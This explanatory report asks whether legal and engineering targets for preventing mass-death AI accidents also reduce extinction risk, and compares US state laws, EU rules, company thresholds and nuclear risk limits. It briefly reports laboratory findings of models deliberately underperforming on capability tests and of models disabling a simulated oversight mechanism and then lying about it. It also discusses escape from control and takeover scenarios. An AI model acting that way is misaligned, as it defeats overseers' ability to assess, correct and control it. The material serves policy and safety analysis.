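# Preventing mass deaths from AI accidents: is it progress toward preventing human extinction?

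## What the question is and the terms it needs

AI safety is research and engineering that tries to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing serious harm. Much of its everyday work concerns accidents, such as a car that fails to brake or control software that overloads a power line. Some people in the field also fear that a future AI system could kill everyone. Laws, company policies and engineering practice set targets for preventing accidents with many deaths, and people who work on AI safety disagree about whether meeting those targets makes human extinction less likely.

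Suppose a railway uses an AI system to control its signals. The system misreads a sensor and clears two trains onto the same track, killing 60 people. Investigators go through the logs, the supplier repairs the fault, and the trains run again. Now suppose a far more capable system, pursuing a goal nobody gave it, kills everyone on Earth, leaving nobody to investigate what went wrong or fix it. An engineer who could reliably prevent the train crash would save 60 lives, but it is much less clear whether the same methods would help prevent the extinction.

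In a 2020 interview included in the online essay *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made a similar comparison between "car doesn't crash" and "humanity doesn't crash". In both cases, something moves through a range of possible conditions, and safety means keeping it in acceptable ones, such as a car on the road with its engine cool or a world that still has people in it. But Critch said that a car crash happens at one place and moment, while many ways of destroying humanity would play out over years and involve many people and systems. He thought solutions to present-day safety problems would carry over "somewhat" to the larger problem, though how far they do is in dispute.

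### Accidents, misuse and competition

An AI accident is harm from an AI system that neither its developer nor its user intended. Crashes involving Comma.ai's driver-assistance device, which owners install in cars they already have, may be an example. According to Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026), the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation in September 2026, after five crashes had killed three people and injured eleven. The regulator is examining whether the cars failed to detect, or to respond to, stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. In one crash, in Louisiana, a Toyota hit an empty police car that stood in the left lane with its emergency lights on, killing two passengers in the Toyota's back seats. The Toyota was running a version of the software that outsiders had modified, so it is not obvious who counts as the developer.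 The investigation is at an early stage, and the regulator has made no finding of a design fault.

In misuse, unlike in an accident, a person means to do the harm or at least uses the system in a plainly unethical way. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, gave realistic fake video made for political disruption as an example of misuse. They thought the usual division into accidents and misuse left out a good deal because it considers only the last step before the harm, when a person abuses the technology or the system goes wrong. Competition between firms or states often leads to that step, and they called the resulting harm structural.

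Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back. AI could make it easier to track missiles and submarines that were previously safe from detection. A government that feared losing them would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if its aims were defensive. The resulting war might involve no AI system at all, and nobody would have misused one. They offered a rough test for distinguishing structural harms like this from accidents and misuse. A change in one party's behaviour, such as an engineer taking more care or a would-be attacker being denied access, would have greatly reduced the risk of an accident or misuse, but it would have done very little to prevent a structural harm because the pressure acts on everyone.

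A single event can fall into more than one category. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The death was an accident because nobody intended it, but it also had a competitive cause that a better vision system would not have removed.

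Writers on AI risk define "accident" differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts harm as an accident only if the developers had good intentions and followed reasonable safety practices, and neither the people nor the AI system realised what the consequences would be. The Uber crash probably would not qualify. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) separates organisational accidents, which it compares to Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle disaster, from "rogue AIs" that escape human control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes mistakes from misalignment. A "mistake" is harm that the AI system did not know it would cause, as when software running a power grid burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. "Misalignment" is harm that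 the system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. The paper uses "know" so loosely that it covers a bias the system absorbed in training.

Shah and colleagues treat mistakes separately, and leave them out of their paper, because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can sharply reduce mistakes, and that severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They point out that the same practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they concede that this is partly because "severe" is such a high bar.

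The word "accident" suggests a malfunction, but an AI system that killed people in pursuit of its own goal would be functioning well. The difference affects the engineering, because a capable AI system might work better when it is being inspected, which ordinary faulty equipment does not do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. The report puts unreliable systems and loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system) under one heading, malfunctions, but treats them as different problems.

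The AI researcher David Krueger argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that most of the risk of extinction from AI is structural, like climate change. He rejected "misuse" because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and "accident" because it makes the outcome sound unforeseeable and so excuses developers who took a known risk for their own benefit. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some word for cases in which an AI kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on, because newcomers tend to assume that any talk of extinction must be about villains. Rob Bensinger worried that "accident" sounds minor, suited to a broken plate. Krueger later said that he objected less to the two words than to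 using them as if they covered everything.

The replies are right that, in ordinary usage, an accident can be foreseeable and somebody's fault. Comma.ai's website warns that vehicles standing still in the lane can affect its cruise control, but a resulting crash would still be unintended. The broad definition also counts harm that the AI system itself pursued as an accident, so long as no developer or user wanted it. One reason to prefer this definition is that a narrow one excludes extinction caused by a misaligned system, so the answer to whether preventing accidents helps prevent extinction would be "no" by definition. Under the broad definition, we need evidence to determine whether a signalling fault and a system with harmful goals have anything in common besides the absence of human intent.

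### From many deaths to extinction

Mass harm is an event that kills or seriously injures many people but that humanity survives and can recover from. Laws and company policies set different thresholds for "many". The Black Death is an extreme example from which humanity recovered. By the figures that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, it killed some 200 million people, the equivalent of four billion today.

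An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects or of its control over its own future. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a permanent dystopia. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a quieter one, in which people and institutions hand one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer take any of them back. The population might still be large, healthy and prosperous. In their account, delegation alone is not an existential catastrophe, because people delegate all the time and keep the power to change their minds. It becomes one only when there is no realistic way to reverse the loss of control.

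Extinction is the death of every human being. A pandemic that killed everyone, including people on remote islands and at polar research stations, would be an extinction. One that left a few thousand people alive would not, although it might end civilisation for good. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that because people live scattered across the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, anyone who claims that AI could cause extinction must show that it could wreck the world's institutions and also explain what would happen to the survivors. They add that avoiding one of these outcomes does not rule out the others. Humanity could meet every target for preventing mass deaths and still lose control of its future without a single disaster.

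Writers also use "existential risk" in different senses. Critch used it only for extinction, because people can agree fairly easily on what extinction is but may never agree on which other futures are as bad. The wider sense, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to spread, includes those futures, so it requires a judgement about what makes a future worth having.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Bengio and colleagues report a laboratory case in which it failed. Researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. An aligned system can still do harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system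 that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a malicious user. Critch's doubt was about many systems acting at once. Each might serve its own user faithfully while together they produced a result that nobody wanted, much as commuters produce air pollution by driving to work.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that far outdid the best scientists, engineers, strategists and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins better than any biologist would not. Shah and colleagues planned for a less capable system, one that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and left the new risks of superintelligence to future work. An approach that works for such a system might therefore still fail for superintelligence, which features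 in most arguments about extinction.

### Three ways to make progress

An intermediate milestone is a stated, checkable safety goal that would not rule out existential catastrophe even if met. One example is "No AI system causes an accident with 60 or more deaths this decade." Such a goal can count as progress in three ways.

Preventing AI accidents is worthwhile whether or not it helps prevent human extinction. If Comma.ai's driver-assistance device turned out to have a fault and a software change fixed it, fewer people would die on the road.

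Preventing mass deaths from AI accidents might lower the probability of extinction directly, by removing a route from a smaller disaster to a larger one, or indirectly, by getting firms and regulators to build safeguards that also work against more dangerous systems.

Preventing an AI accident can also show that a safety method works, or give engineers practice and data that they will need later. In their 2020 paper on AI and human existence, Critch and Krueger write that today's AI systems raise safety issues whose solutions "could be relevant to existential safety". Some writers think that these lessons run out early, because people would get no second try with the first system able to kill everyone.

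A milestone can make one of these three kinds of progress without the others. Repairing a braking system saves lives and may do nothing else. An agreement among governments not to build AI beyond a certain level of ability might lower the chance of extinction, but it would save nobody this year and teach engineers little about how to make such a system safe. Krueger remarked in the same 2023 discussion that the world could simply forgo dangerous technologies if it coordinated well enough. A laboratory result that stops models from disabling their oversight saves no lives on the day of publication, and its value depends on whether the method still works on more capable models. So the claim that a milestone "is progress" is hard to assess without knowing which kind is meant. Two people can agree on every fact about a safety target and disagree about whether it is progress, because one is counting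 the lives saved and the other is thinking about extinction.

### Separable problems

Two problems are separable if progress on one changes neither the chance of solving the other nor the value of working on it. Preventing railway collisions and preserving medieval manuscripts are separable in practice. The definition has two parts because problems can be linked in either way. Suppose rules against accidents led every AI company to install good monitoring, and the monitoring also caught systems that were trying to escape control. The chance of preventing extinction would rise, and a further million dollars spent on monitoring to prevent extinction might achieve less than before, because the companies would already have done the obvious things. The problems would also fail to be separable if the link were harmful, for example if a long run without accidents persuaded people to trust AI systems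 with more than they should. Separability can be a matter of degree, as Critch's "somewhat" suggests.

If progress on preventing AI accidents also helps prevent extinction, a researcher who makes today's systems more reliable is working on both problems, a funder can support both with the same grant, and a law against mass-casualty accidents is a partial defence against extinction. If the problems are separable, extinction needs its own research, money and legislation, however much progress is made on accidents.

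## How many deaths make a catastrophe: the definitions in use

A crash that kills three people is not mass harm and a pandemic that kills ten million is, but any exact line between them is a choice. Legislators in three American states set the threshold for AI disasters at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The European Union's rules for the same companies set no number, and some AI companies have used much higher thresholds of their own.

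### The American state laws

California acted first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. The Act applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the leading edge.

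Under the Act, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
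- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

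The Act counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an incident with 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries would qualify. A model that stole more than $1 billion without human supervision would also qualify, even if nobody was hurt. The Act requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no minimum probability, and developers choose their own tests for it.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and address catastrophic risks, but it does not ban models that pose such risks. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An incident can be reportable even if it harms far fewer than 50 people. Loss of control of a model is reportable once it has caused a single death or bodily injury. Deception is reportable even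 if it harms nobody, provided that the model used it outside a test to get around its developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Act does not define "loss of control", which leaves developers some room to decide what to report.

The list of routes narrows the definition more than the number does. Suppose again that an AI signalling system misreads a sensor and 60 people die in a rail collision. Even if the supplier had built the system on a frontier model, the crash would probably fall outside the definition. Nobody made a weapon, and the system did not evade anyone's control. The remaining route is conduct that would be a listed crime if a person did it. A human signaller who put two trains on one track by mistake might face a manslaughter charge, but manslaughter is not on the list, and murder normally requires intent or something close to it. Lawyers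 could argue about a particular case, but on a plain reading an ordinary malfunction could kill any number of people in California without being a catastrophe under SB 53. The state might therefore have many mass-death accidents and no catastrophic incidents. The listed routes are closer to the ones that people worried about extinction have in mind.

The threshold was more than 100 people in an earlier version of the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and more than 50 in a later Assembly analysis. The enacted law requires the state's Department of Technology to consider every year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of "catastrophic risk".

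New York has adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations without enough detail. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed with the legislature on changes that would bring it into line with California's law. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the 2025 article with a new one containing the California definition. The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers in New York will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

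Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* again covers a single incident that harms more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The main addition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), is a mandatory independent third-party audit. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts share the same core. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks. There is much less agreement on how large a harm those frameworks should address.

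### Europe and the companies

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to deal with "systemic risks", and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes how they can do so. The Code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control. None of the four depends on a number of deaths or a sum of money, so a provider that follows the Code has to assess the risk of losing control of its model whether or not anybody would die.

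Under the AI Act, the death of one person, or serious harm to one person's health, is enough to trigger the duty to report a serious incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the duty still has key limitations, and that incidents like one in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act in light of its purpose.

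Large developers had written safety frameworks before any state required them. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the law would formalise what it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft were already doing. However, the companies' definitions of harm were less demanding than the law's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used similar figures. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to "severe harm" without giving a number.

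| Definition | People | Money | Single incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | No number | No number | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands dead | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |
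| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No number | No number | No |

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, OpenAI's threshold is about forty times as high as California's in lives and at least two hundred times as high in money. A chemical attack that killed 300 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition but would fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic (2026) has since moved towards the states' figure, at least for legislation, by recommending in its June 2026 policy paper, *Advanced AI Framework*, that governments define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. The paper concentrates on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of those, because the company judged that they could cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm in the near term.

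### A threshold for halting a model

In the state laws, the 50-person threshold mostly determines what developers have to assess and write about. In autumn 2026 Anthropic proposed using it to decide when a government could stop a model. On 16 October Politico reported that the company had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays the report, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. California's law also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and unsupervised crimes other than hacking.

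Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. Outside evaluators would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found such a risk. The bill would also override some state laws. In early November, the law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress. The firm added that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

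Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) argued that the threshold was too high because the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. It also objected that the list of routes left out harms such as AI-powered fraud. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had taken the threshold directly from California law, and that the threshold did not free companies from liability or restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. He conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" so that the national standard would be as strong as possible.

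Cimino is right that victims of a model that killed five people could still sue. But Politico reports that the draft bars every federal department and agency except Commerce from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. If so, no federal body could suspend that model unless it also posed an imminent risk to more than 50 people, and the complaint in Mother Jones is largely justified on the power to suspend models.

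In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Cimino that the thresholds had always been a compromise, with worried people pushing them down and industry pushing them up. He thought the Hugging Face incident had shown how badly they worked, because an event that caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage "would not trigger anything", although any reasonable person would want companies to report it.

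Mowshowitz makes a stronger case about how people arrived at the number than about the incident. The draft's condition for halting a model is a risk of more than 50 casualties, and a model that breaks out without hurting anyone may be good evidence of such a risk. Cimino also pointed out that the draft requires developers to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Still, a judge would have to infer an imminent risk to more than 50 people from an escape that harmed nobody, and a developer's lawyers would dispute that inference.

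Cimino and Mowshowitz also disagreed on a more basic question, whether the dangers of frontier models are like those regulators already handle. Cimino compared the power to halt a model with existing emergency powers over unsafe workplaces and dangerous chemicals. Mowshowitz answered that those are ordinary dangers, where a regulator weighs harms against benefits, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. Cimino's comparison is sensible if AI disasters will resemble factory accidents, but if one could be permanent, a court hearing before the shutdown may come too late.

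Other critics were divided. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects several reactions. Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock, of the think tank Institute for Law & AI, found it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives, especially on emergency shutdowns. He allowed that someone who took safety seriously might still prefer weaker shutdown powers if they expected a president to abuse such powers against a company he disliked.

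### Grading loss of control

Most of these rules mention loss of control, but few people who use the phrase agree on what it means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety research organisation, collected definitions and found that they differ on how capable the AI system must be, whether the problem is a lack of control or only of oversight, and whether people could ever regain control. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines it to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Experts who met in Shanghai in 2025 reserved the term for systems outside anyone's control that pose catastrophic and existential risks. Under the EU Code a loss of control may be reversible, while the *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases with no clear way to regain control. The aviation, nuclear and defence industries don't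 offer a single definition either, since each uses the phrase in several senses of its own.

Stix and colleagues worried that policymakers without a clear definition would raise the alarm over trivial events and miss the early signs of serious ones. In November 2025 they proposed to grade loss of control along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started. They distinguished three degrees:

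- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Its economic cost stays below the threshold that US agencies use for events of national importance. An AI agent that deletes a company's records before an engineer shuts it down would be a deviation.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
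- Strict loss of control is as severe as possible and permanent. Their example is human extinction.

To find the boundaries, they searched the literature for concrete scenarios and plotted 12 of them on a graph. They used economic impact rather than casualties as a stand-in for severity and persistence, and gave each axis an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100. They concede that none of the boundaries is exact and offer them as "intuitions" for talking about the subject. They did not estimate how likely any scenario is, and they left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method.

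The scheme improves on a single threshold, which treats 51 deaths and extinction alike, by separating out disasters that people survive and contain. Its weakness is that it measures both axes in money. Persistence matters because a harm can be mild and permanent, or terrible and brief, and a single economic figure may not distinguish the two. Economic measurement works worst at the top of the scale, because extinction would leave no economy in which to measure the loss, and a world that had lost control of its future might have a booming one. The graph is therefore better evidence that researchers have very different events in mind when they write about loss of control than of how far apart those events are.

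### Four hard cases

The state laws' threshold of more than 50 deaths is less strict than it looks, because serious injuries count too. If an accident killed 49 people and two others lost limbs, the total would be 51. The laws also concern the risk that a model poses, and an escaped model that has just killed 49 people plainly poses a risk to more than 50. California's developers would have to report such an accident after the first injury in any case. The exact number therefore matters less than the laws' list of ways a model can cause the harm, which would exclude the same accident with 490 deaths if it came from an ordinary malfunction.

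Ten thousand deaths spread over many small incidents are a much bigger problem for the state laws. A medical assistant built on a frontier model might recommend a slightly excessive dose of a common heart drug, and 10,000 patients might die of it over three years, one at a time, in different towns. The total would be about two hundred times the threshold, but no single incident would come near it. Even if the laws listed unsupervised bad advice as a route, the single-incident rule would exclude these deaths. The Comma.ai crashes follow the same pattern on a much smaller scale.

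The single-incident rule has some merit. It keeps ordinary product defects, which courts and product regulators already handle, out of a law about disasters, and a slow run of deaths usually gives people time to notice the pattern and withdraw the product. But the state laws do not define "single incident", and some cases could go either way. If a model escaped its developer and altered prescriptions in thousands of hospitals, killing one or two patients in each, a prosecutor could call the escape one incident and a defence lawyer could count thousands. A definition that added up all the deaths from one fault over a stated period would avoid this dispute and would also cover the heart drug. However, it would include many everyday harms that nobody thinks of as catastrophes.

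Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and the survivors rebuild over the following century. Forecasters often use a tenth of humanity as their threshold for a catastrophe. Under the state laws, the pandemic would fall in the same category as an attack that killed 51 people, because the laws set a minimum but no higher grades. Stix and colleagues would presumably call it bounded if it followed a loss of control. It would be mass harm but not an existential catastrophe, since people recovered.

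That judgement depends on what happens afterwards. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that even civilisation-scale harm is not existential if people survive, can restore enough of civilisation, and can still direct their own affairs, even if the society they rebuild is unlike the old one. Nobody would know in the week after the pandemic whether those conditions held. The dead could be counted at once, but the count would not show whether the harm was existential. A disaster that killed fewer people could be worse for humanity's future if it left the survivors unable to recover.

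In the last case, nobody dies. People permanently lose control through gradual delegation, as in the quiet scenario that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. That would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53 and the laws modelled on it. The systems might be evading control, which is one of the listed routes, but nobody would have died, been hurt or lost property. It would also not be reportable as a loss of control, since that requires a death or bodily injury. The provision on deception applies only where the deception shows a materially higher "catastrophic risk", which is defined by the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion.

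The $1 billion property clause could cover a violent takeover before anyone died, because an AI system that seized power would probably have to take more than that amount of other people's property. The clause does not cover a case in which people hand over control willingly. Changing the 50-person threshold would not help either, since nobody dies. Of the definitions in use, the EU Code's comes closest to covering this case, because it treats loss of control as a risk in its own right. But providers assess one model at a time, and if a society gradually gave up control to thousands of models, there might be no single model whose assessment should have raised the alarm.

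## How a target for preventing mass deaths is set and tested

The American state laws specify how many casualties count as a catastrophe, but they set no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have set such limits, called risk thresholds, for decades. They choose a size of harm, decide how often it would be tolerable, and require operators to stay below that frequency.

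### Turning "do not kill many people" into a number

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries set safety targets. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A single aircraft would have to fly without a break for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours, but a fleet of 20,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 17 years. If the failure rate were exactly at the limit, that fleet would lose about one aircraft to such a failure in that time. The target permits some deaths, and it applies to an activity that people repeat millions of times.

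Limits on individual risk instead cap one person's chance of death. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Koessler and colleagues found that regulators set such limits by looking at the risks people already accept, copying limits from other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to copy, which may be why so many use one in a million.

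Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the yearly likelihood they accept ranges from 1 in a million, under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, under Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations.

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Operators must reduce a tolerable risk until further reductions would cost far more than they were worth. HSE's guideline limits on an individual's risk of death are 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public.

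A limit on each person's risk does not account for how many people could die at once. Suppose 1,000 people live beside a chemical works and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of being killed by it. If the deaths happen one at a time, the works kills about one resident a century. If the only danger is an explosion that would kill all 1,000, each resident's risk is the same, but the explosion would happen about once every 100,000 years. HSE observed that individual risk figures do not capture how people react to such a disaster.

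Regulators therefore also use frequency-death curves, usually called F-N curves. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The curve never rises as N grows, because every accident that kills at least 100 people also kills at least 10. A regulator draws a limit on the same graph, and a plant fails if its curve goes above the limit.

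HSE published one point on such a limit. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion applies to one major industrial activity, such as a chemical complex on one site or a pipeline. A hundred such sites, each exactly at the limit, would together have an accident of that size about every 50 years on average. The American AI laws also use the number 50, though HSE counts only deaths.

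HSE based the figure on a political decision about one place, the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE called its criteria guidelines to interpret with common sense, and warned that this criterion might not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

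### Extending the limit to eight billion deaths

One could extend the HSE line to human extinction by using an assumption from HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for inspectors of chemical plants that HSE has since withdrawn. Under that guidance, the tolerable frequency falls in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, so an accident that killed ten times as many people would be tolerable one tenth as often. Given the 50-death criterion, the highest tolerable yearly frequency is then 0.01 divided by N, the number of deaths. The figures below are this report's own calculations from that formula, and HSE has never endorsed them.

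| Deaths in one event (at least) | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million a year |
| 800 million (a tenth of humanity) | 1 in 80 billion a year |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion a year, or about 1 in 10¹² |

The last row is of very little use as a target for preventing extinction. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets the limit for accidents with 100 or more deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year, which is ten times as strict as the formula's limit in the second row. If the formula is already off by a factor of ten after one doubling, it can't be trusted after 27 doublings.

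The result also depends heavily on the assumption of inverse proportion. In 1980 a committee advising the US nuclear regulator proposed giving extra weight to accidents with many early deaths by raising the number of deaths to the power 1.2. The same exponent would lower the limit for extinction to about 1 in 35 trillion a year, more than forty times as strict. HSE's guidance mentioned research that questioned this kind of weighting. Reasonable people can disagree about the exponent, and at eight billion deaths a small change in it greatly changes the limit.

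Under HSE's limit on individual risk, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of extinction would be just tolerable. Extinction would kill everybody, so that chance would add 1 in 10,000 to each person's yearly risk of death, which is HSE's limit for members of the public. By the extended line, the same chance would be 80 million times too high.

The deeper problem is that HSE's limits assume a bargain in which some people accept a danger because they or their neighbours benefit, and survivors can change the terms after an accident. Extinction would leave no survivors to do that, and the people who would have lived later never had a part in the bargain. HSE noted that regulators have no agreed way to weigh the fear of affecting future generations irreversibly.

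### Stand-in goals

After a regulator sets a numerical target, it still has to find out whether a plant meets it. Nuclear engineers cannot test this by waiting for reactors to kill people, so they set goals for earlier events that are easier to estimate. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces how the agency came to do this.

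The first method for estimating the risk from an American power reactor as a number appeared in 1975. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called for numerical goals, and the NRC adopted its final policy in 1986. Under that policy, nuclear accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of sudden accidental death for people near a plant, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 per cent to their risk of dying from cancer. A later industry method, which the NRC accepted with some clarifications, converted these goals into yearly risks of 1 in 2 million for an early death within a mile of the site and 1 in 500,000 for a cancer death within ten miles.

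Such small changes are impractical to work out routinely for each plant, so the NRC's staff used two substitute targets for existing reactors. Core damage, in which the fuel overheats and is badly damaged, should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 years.

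Engineers estimate these frequencies by following possible accidents step by step. If a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, core damage by that route will happen about once in 100,000 years. Adding the frequencies of all the routes gives the reactor's total frequency of core damage. If the containment building fails in one of every ten cases of core damage, releases will be a tenth as frequent as core damage.

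The NRC's advisers said a good stand-in for a goal should be simpler than the goal, consistent with it, widely applicable and understandable to the public. It should give grounds for believing that operators are meeting the goal, without being so strict that it accidentally becomes a new policy. The NRC's experience suggests this is hard. Its staff spent years trying to define a "large release" that should happen less than once in a million years. They gave up in 1993 after concluding that any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals.

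A stand-in can also be too narrow. The 1986 goals cover deaths but not contaminated land, although NRC staff pointed out that Chernobyl had shown how much contamination harms a society. They raised the issue again after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the NRC chose to update its guidance on costs and benefits rather than consider a separate policy on property damage. A reactor could meet every goal and still risk making a region uninhabitable. The standard calculations also reflect a plant's design more than how well its staff run it, which the advisers considered a serious gap.

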